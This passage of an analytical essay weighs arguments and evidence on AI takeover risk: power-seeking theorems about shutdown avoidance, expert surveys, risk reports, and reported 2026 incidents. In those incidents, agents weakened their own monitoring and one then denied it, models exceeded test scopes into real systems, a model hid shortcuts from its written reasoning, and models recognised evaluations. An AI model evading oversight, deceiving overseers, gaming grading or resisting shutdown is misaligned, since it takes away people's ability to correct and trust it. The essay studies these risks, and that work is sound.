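The instrumental convergence thesis depends more on an AI's capability than the orthogonality thesis does. To resist shutdown as a means to its goals, an AI must know that people can switch it off and be able to plan around them, which requires what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. Ordinary people have this awareness, so an AI would not need to be superintelligent to see that power is useful.

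An agent may see that power would be useful and still not pursue it. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates two claims that Bostrom's statement of the thesis combines. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. A poet could write more with ten million dollars, but few poets take up banking, because it would take up their time and they care about other things too. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that how strongly the second claim follows also depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal only means making success slightly more likely, then power promotes nearly every goal, but an agent may have little reason to pursue such a small gain.

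Seeking power would probably take less effort and carry less risk as AI became more capable. A weak AI that tried to take over would almost certainly fail and lose whatever it had, while a superintelligence might risk very little. It is therefore more plausible that a superintelligence would seek power to achieve its goals than that a human-level AI would, unless the human-level AI had many allies.

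The risk would also depend on how much power an AI wanted. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to states, which seek power but do not always destroy their competitors, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. An AI with a modest concern for humans might take control but leave them alive. That would make extinction less likely, but people could still permanently lose control of their future.

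*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes another item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of goals. It concludes that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal is not irrational if it then fails to pursue it, because it no longer has that goal. This may be right about rationality, but in practice an AI that still had the old goal when it learned of a planned change would have a reason to prevent it, much as a committed vegetarian might refuse a pill that caused a craving for meat.

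### The power-seeking theorems

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They considered agents that always take the best action under their reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent might be in. Then they asked which actions would be best under most reward functions.

In a small example, an agent can choose among four outcomes that are equally easy to reach, and one of them is shutdown. Someone draws a random reward between 0 and 1 for each outcome. Since all four rewards come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest:

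P(shutdown is best) = 1/4

Shutdown rules out three other outcomes, and three times out of four, one of those is better for the agent. The agent therefore usually does better by avoiding shutdown, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

If a more capable agent can reach more outcomes, shutdown is best even less often. But the result also depends on drawing every reward from the same distribution. That condition would fail if, for example, training added half a point to the reward for shutting down when asked.

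| Outcomes the agent can reach, including shutdown | Shutdown is best, with identical draws | Shutdown is best, with the extra half point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 88% |
| 4 | 25% | 73% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 100 | 1% | 51% |

If the rewards for all outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, the agent almost always avoids shutdown once it has enough options. Adding half a point to shutdown's reward keeps it the best outcome at least half the time, because half of its possible rewards are then higher than the maximum for any other outcome.

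The theorems are hard to apply to real AI mainly because developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. They train it on human writing and then reward particular behaviour, which can include accepting correction. The theorems assume that every reward is equally likely and do not show which rewards training will produce. Yet the extra half point also assumes that what an AI learned about shutdown in training will still hold in situations it has never met, which nobody can guarantee.

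The theorems are also limited because they describe perfect agents, whereas trained models make mistakes. An appendix to "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also shows that an action that gives an agent more power can be less likely to be the best one, because gaining power may divert the agent from its goal.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test Bostrom's list, granting for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random. Even then, Gallow finds only three general biases: agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve their desires and that leave them more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards the other items on the list, and concludes that the results support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. A preference for keeping options open could still bring an AI into conflict with anyone who wanted to switch it off, but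 that preference can be slight, and it falls far short of a plan to seize the world's resources.

The theory therefore suggests that if an AI has far-reaching goals that training has not tied closely to human wishes, and is capable enough to plan around people, it will often have some reason to resist them. Whether training produces such an AI is an empirical question.

### Mistakes, over-persistence and unintended goals

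Different causes can lead an AI to do something its developers never wanted. It might be mistaken about its situation. It might ignore the limits people set in order to finish the task they gave it, which OpenAI calls over-persistence. Or it might be pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

| Cause | What the AI is trying to do | Evidence that would point to it | Likely effect of greater capability |
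|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | What people asked, under a false belief | It behaves properly once it knows the facts | Fewer mistakes, but more damage from each |
| Over-persistence | What people asked, by forbidden means | The misbehaviour helps the task and stops when the task ends | More ways around each limit, unless training also teaches restraint |
| Unintended goal | Something else | It seeks the same result across unrelated tasks, even when this harms its assigned work | More chance of success and of hiding the goal |

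*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into real organisations' systems without authorisation during Anthropic's tests of their hacking skills. These incidents look like mistakes. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the test wrongly and connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case of similar or greater severity. That suggests such events were rare, although in most of those transcripts the model probably had no comparable opportunity.

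In another case, a model's behaviour is harder to blame on a false belief that it was in a simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models, so this rate is not an estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour. But it happened too often to be a freak event, and if the model went outside the exercise to find the flag, the natural description is over-persistence.

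OpenAI has published more cases than any other source here, with 19 by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the latest batch involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new incidents "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers an earlier batch, the first under a new disclosure framework, which included an agent that removed the "obligation to be subservient". Language models have learned from many stories about rebellious machines, so one can produce a phrase that sounds like a bid for independence without having a lasting wish to be free.

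Later in October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. According to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said that this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The denial makes the benign reading hard to accept, because an agent that simply misread its instructions would have no obvious reason to lie about the result. However, models also make false statements about their own actions by mistake.

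Over-persistence deserves attention even though it has been called "benign". An agent that disables monitoring because the monitoring slows it down is pursuing the kind of subgoal Omohundro predicted, in order to finish an ordinary task. The same habit could be dangerous in a stronger AI, even one with no hatred of people and no strange goal such as maximizing paperclips. But an agent whose only goal is to finish its current task has little reason to conspire with others for years, so over-persistence is better evidence for accidents than for a long-planned takeover.

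None of these counts shows that more capable models behave worse, because in 2026 companies also gave their agents more work and access, looked harder for misbehaviour, and published more of what they found. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger judged most current language models "pretty well aligned". Hubinger would probably have chosen the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical human, but was still very worried about later models. The warning of more than a 10% chance of catastrophe came the following year.

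### What Google learned from a training accident

Researchers often try to tell an over-persistent agent from one with a hidden goal by reading the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how easily training can make this evidence unreliable. In one run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

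The model may not have intended to deceive anyone. Training penalised certain words, so it produced fewer of them. For an overseer, the effect is much the same as that of deliberate deception, because the written reasoning becomes a worse guide to what the model is doing. A developer trying to get rid of misbehaviour could therefore train a model to conceal it.

Google's results for Gemini 4 Argon were more encouraging. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to. In rare cases during training, it tried to game its grading by seeking a high score instead of doing the work. These tests are evidence against a crude, constant urge to escape control. They are weaker evidence about a model that can recognise a test, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as capability rises, as with Bostrom's treacherous turn. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations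 of its own assessment that models may notice evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

### Whether misbehaviour becomes more coherent

To take over, an AI would need to pursue the wrong goal consistently through a long series of actions. An AI that kept changing direction might cause accidents but would be bad at carrying out a takeover. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI errors become more or less consistent as models improve. The title refers to an earlier conjecture by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently.

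They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has high bias and no variance, while one that picks a different answer each time has high variance. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error. It ranges from 0, when all the errors are consistent, to 1, when they are all inconsistent.

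The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions about risky behaviour, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Sonnet 4 answered a question about risky behaviour differently almost every time.

In every setting, errors became less coherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so to control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still less coherent, although about equally accurate.

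The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, the errors of Qwen3 models became more coherent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, the errors became less coherent or stayed about the same, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

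Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their work is some of the best evidence against the classic story of AI takeover, but it has limits that matter here.

Error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model makes fewer errors of both kinds. If bias² falls from 90 to 5 and variance from 10 to 5, for example, error-incoherence rises from 10% to 50%, although the model is safer in both respects. The measure also doesn't capture what goal a model's successful work serves, so an AI with an unintended goal could make random mistakes and still reach it.

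The tasks had correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives fitted them well. They think the opposite pattern is possible when developers reward the wrong thing. As models improve, random error and failure to learn the objective could both shrink towards zero, leaving the gap between the objective and what people really wanted. A very capable AI would then consistently pursue an objective that its developers had specified badly.

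The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time at METR tasks that take people around a week, and a system that constantly lost track of its aim could not do that. Averaging many attempts reduces variance, as the experiments with o4-mini confirmed, though an agent can't average actions that it can't undo. Companies also want agents that can keep to a plan and are paying to make them better at it, so it would be unwise to rely on incoherence for protection.

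### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the danger from the models it had in July. It claimed that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards were likely to prevent catastrophe from several milder kinds of misalignment. It called the prevention of catastrophe from severe and pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

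Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

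The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Bias toward the company therefore probably does not explain what they wrote.

The risk from AI can rise with its capability even if its goals stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned and a 0.1% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it were. The risk is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. If that second chance rises to 10% for a later model, and developers have learned nothing more about alignment, the risk becomes 1%, a hundred times higher. A low risk rating based on a model's limited abilities therefore has to be justified again each time models improve, whereas one based on good alignment might carry over to a stronger model.

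Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. There are also signs that models are becoming too capable for their weakness to keep the risk low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But with much greater access to Anthropic's private data, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Models that pass such a threshold can help build their successors. If developers still cannot rule out misalignment by then, they will be relying on monitoring that METR has already found to be weaker than it looked.

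## How far risk estimates depend on human-level AI

One way to measure how much risk estimates depend on AI's capabilities is to ask the same people for two estimates, one assuming that AI stays well below human level and one assuming that it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute did something close to this in May and June 2026, in the ninth round of its expert panel, LEAP. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes two scenarios that panellists had to imagine. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The panellists then estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

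| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimated risk by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one. Risk may depend more on capability than this suggests, because the two worlds differ only in what AI can do by 2030. In the slow world, AI could still reach human level in 2045 and cause a catastrophe later, and the 2% estimate for that world includes this possibility. AI could not reach human level before 2030 in the slow world, and the two estimates of risk by that date differ by a factor of more than twelve. However, the percentages are so small that a slight change in either could change this ratio considerably.

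The capability premise therefore accounts for most of the risk these experts see. If someone gives the rapid world a 25% chance and treats every other case as slow, the total risk is 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%), of which 2.5 points come from the rapid world.

The median expert also attributed a larger share of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid-progress scenario (67%) than in the slow one (about 30%). Panellists who gave AI a large share argued that AI is becoming involved in every kind of catastrophe, so it is hard to imagine one without it. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial in their own right.

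These figures cover misuse as well as misalignment, and a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors. The 10% for the rapid world happens to equal Ord's estimate for misaligned AI, but Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe. The estimates also depend heavily on the threshold of harm. The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

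### Surveys of AI researchers

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The survey included four questions about extremely bad outcomes, with each of the last three below given to a different random group.

| What researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
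| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same | 10% | 19% |

Only the question in the top row told respondents to assume human-level AI, and it produced the lowest mean. If doubts about whether AI would become that capable had been lowering the other estimates, this question should have produced the highest figures. The most likely reason it didn't is that most researchers already expected human-level AI to arrive eventually, so the assumption made little difference to their estimates. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047.

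The answers also aren't very consistent with each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Limiting the question to 100 years also didn't lower the median. A median of 5% or 10% is better evidence that researchers take the danger seriously than that they have calculated its size.

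In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk was named by 3%, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for other misuse and 9% for misinformation. The low figure may not mean that few researchers were concerned about existential risk, because the question asked only for their greatest worry.

The two surveys are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about something almost certain to happen. Grace's respondents appear to have thought this way, as 86% said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan's survey also had about fifty categories of answer, so no single worry was likely to get a large share. Another 4% of O'Donovan's respondents named alignment and control.

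O'Donovan's survey also gives a rough measure of how much worry about existential risk depends on expecting AGI. About half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Few in either group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but the share was 5% among those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% among those who did not. Researchers who doubted AGI were much more likely to worry about hype. The comparison can't show that belief in AGI caused the worry about existential risk or alignment, and respondents decided for themselves what AGI meant.

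### The dispute over method

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction at all. They argue that this treats people who build AI as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. They also point out that AI Impacts, the organisation behind Grace's survey, focuses on existential risk.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, Katja Grace defends the survey and criticises O'Donovan's. Grace gives response rates of 15% for the AI Impacts survey and 4% for O'Donovan's, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for their own. Both figures for O'Donovan's survey are correct, because 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited (7.6%) started the survey, but only 4,260 responses (4%) remained in the final data.

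Critics of the AI Impacts survey suspect that people who fear AI were more likely to take part. Grace answers that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The best evidence against this bias is that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median estimate of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment.

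That convincingly answers the suspicion that a worried minority produced the result. It doesn't answer O'Donovan's more basic objection, because a representative sample of AI researchers may still be poor at predicting the future. Grace's respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and it took about three. Respondents also gave an even chance of AI automating every task by 2047, but of automating every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

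Grace accepts that the estimates are rough, but argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate a technology or speed up its development already depends on someone's view of how harmful it will be. The survey also disproves the once common claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction.

### Surveys of specialists in AI risk

People who work on AI risk know the arguments better than most AI researchers do, but many of them chose the work because the arguments had already persuaded them. A 2021 survey partly avoided this problem by asking respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, instead of asking how likely one was. They then divided the probability between five scenarios and an "other" option. The survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied.

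The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI taking control: the sudden takeover associated with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Christiano's two ways to fail. The median respondent gave these three a combined 50%. Specialists therefore attributed about half of the existential risk from AI to something other than an AI takeover. This is not quite the share that would remain without human-level AI, because the other scenarios could also involve very capable systems.

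The five scenarios had similar medians, but specialists did not agree that they were about equally likely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Their median confidence in their answers was also low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario, a sudden AI takeover. They may have come to doubt that AI would improve so abruptly, or decided that another disaster would probably happen first. They replied five years before AI began to speed up AI research noticeably, so some might now raise their estimates again.

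In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the answers also include risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The respondents were a highly selected group, since few people build a career around preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely. A critic of the survey also said that the invitations favoured one circle within AI safety, which might represent about 30% of the thinking on the subject. The median is useful for understanding what leaders in this field believe, but not as an estimate of expert opinion in general.

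Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25² ≈ 0.06). Human-level AI could be essential to the danger and still explain little of the disagreement among these attendees, because all of them gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2027 and 2045. The survey had nobody who thought AGI was centuries away to compare them with.

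Many attendees were also concerned about people misusing AI that follows instructions. Of the 59, 43 wanted their community to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, they favoured slightly less for preventing takeover by misaligned AI.

### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get beyond selected groups by having people with different expertise argue with each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including specialists in each danger and superforecasters. The institute rewarded them for both accuracy and persuading others. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the specialists and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and that few people changed their minds.

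| Median estimate for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 12% and the superforecasters put it at 2%, close to the estimates that LEAP's experts later gave for the rapid and slow worlds respectively. This might mean that the superforecasters gave lower estimates because they expected less capable AI.

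A follow-up project showed that this explanation is mostly wrong. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried experts spent a median of 31 hours. By the end, the median worried expert gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

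Yet both groups expected human-level AI. The institute asked about "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance by 2100, slightly more than the worried experts' 88%. If all of the risk came from such AI, the risk once it existed would be about 23% for the worried experts (20 ÷ 88) and 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12 ÷ 90). The worried experts' estimate would then be about 170 times the sceptics', almost the same ratio as between their original estimates.

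The groups agreed about human-level AI but disagreed about what would follow. They differed on how soon AI would become superintelligent (far beyond humans in every relevant domain), how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The worried experts' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

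The disagreement was also partly about timing and severity. The institute defined an existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so permanent disempowerment without a collapse did not count. When it asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimate was 40% among the worried experts and 30% among the sceptics. These outcomes included the death of half of humanity and a lasting fall in well-being to very low levels.

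Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was METR or a similar group discovering that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow a typical pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. The sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 came closer to such a demonstration than anything the sceptics had seen in 2023.

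Accuracy on short-term questions does not show who is right about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute later examined 38 questions from the original tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. That is a reason to expect human-level AI sooner than they did, but it may not change the sceptics' estimates of extinction risk much, since they already thought such AI very likely this century.

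### Other explanations for the disagreement

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their answers formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a tool that had no goals of its own and that people could always switch off, while those in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives for survival and control.

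Capability mattered more in this survey than in the follow-up to the tournament. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and 42% agreed that it was "too far away to be worth worrying about". That opinion should be rarer after the results of 2026. But an expert who thinks of AI as a tool could accept that AGI is close and still not worry, because they would see a more capable AI as a tool too.

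Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments, because 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Reading a short passage about the dangers had no clear effect on the experts' views. In Grace's survey, people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk estimate as everyone else.

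In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied people's reasoning rather than numerical estimates. They used several language models to extract this reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and rarely disagreed about present facts.

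For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up, as spam filters have with spam, while Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever would require complex software that never had a bug. These results come from podcast guests, who are not typical researchers, but they are consistent with those of the tournament's follow-up. Evidence about how capable AI is today will not end the dispute, because the two sides draw different conclusions from it.

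### How much weight the numbers can bear

Small changes in a question can change risk estimates by far more than experts and superforecasters differ. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked the question, enough to turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of other unlikely events. A member of the institute's staff thought that the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a hundredth as large would still turn 5% into about 1 in 200,000.

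The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that clear evidence of an existential risk might arrive too late to act on. It objects that governments still have to set priorities, and that they spend little time worrying about an alien invasion. This is a good reason not to base a law on whether the risk is 5% or 10%. Ignoring the numbers altogether would go too far, because anyone who wants governments to disregard the risk is also relying on a guess, which is that the risk is very small.

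Comparisons between the estimates are probably more reliable than the estimates themselves. Someone who tends to give high numbers will do so for both of LEAP's scenarios, so much of the error will cancel out when one number is divided by the other. The fivefold difference is therefore better evidence of how much capability matters than the 10% is of how large the risk is. The difference could still be somewhat exaggerated, since people who see two scenarios side by side may feel they should give different answers.

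### Four ways to survive

The same dependence can be studied with arithmetic. Cappelen and colleagues start from the ways in which humanity might survive AI, instead of listing the steps to disaster as Carlsmith does. They describe four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it so.
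- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It requires every story to fail, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure, each assuming that the earlier stories have already failed:

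P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

Someone who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance of success gets a 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25%, chance that all four fail. The table uses the article's illustrative outlooks and adds the results of removing the technical plateau, and then the ban as well. The other probabilities can stay the same because they already assume that the earlier stories failed.

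| Outlook | Chance of a technical plateau | Destruction, with all four stories | Without a technical plateau | Without either plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist (90% for every story) | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist (50% for every story) | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Puts most hope in alignment | 10% | 21.6% | 24% | 30% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 5% | 47.9% | 50.4% | 72% |
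| Pessimist (10% for every story) | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% | 81% |

Ruling out a technical plateau multiplies the strong optimist's risk estimate by ten and doubles the moderate optimist's. The others already expect extremely powerful AI, so their estimates rise by about a tenth or less. The capability premise therefore has the most effect on the estimates of people whose optimism depends on rejecting it. If the evidence of 2026 led the moderate optimist to lower the chance of a technical plateau from 50% to 10%, their risk estimate would rise from 6.25% to 11.25%.

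Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" AI by whether it has the abilities required to threaten humanity's survival, not by whether it reaches human-level intelligence, though they argue that systems of roughly that level might qualify. Their definition moves part of the victory premise into the capability premise, so even if an AI surpassed every mathematician, a technical plateau could still keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.

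Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight must together succeed more than 75% of the time to keep the risk below 5%. If AI is certain to become extremely powerful, they must succeed more than 95% of the time. Svarc, replying to Cappelen and colleagues, asks whether their arguments show that the strong optimist's 90% chance for each story is unreasonable. The question is fair because showing that a story faces serious difficulties does not show how likely it is to fail. The calculation also covers thousands of years, so its risk estimates should be higher than forecasts of the risk by 2100.

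The method may also overestimate the risk by leaving out ways to survive. In another commentary on Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes a world where many superhuman AIs do not share human goals but stop one another from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as an unusual kind of AI oversight, but Dung replies that people will still underestimate the chance of survival if they don't consider this scenario when choosing their numbers. Adding one more survival story with a 50% chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's risk estimate to about 3%.

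Arguments like Carlsmith's have the opposite weakness, because they can leave out ways humanity could be destroyed. Dung therefore suggests treating an estimate from survival stories as an upper bound and one from destruction stories as a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. But both bounds depend on the probabilities people give to each step, so someone who is too confident in alignment could easily produce an upper bound that is far too low.
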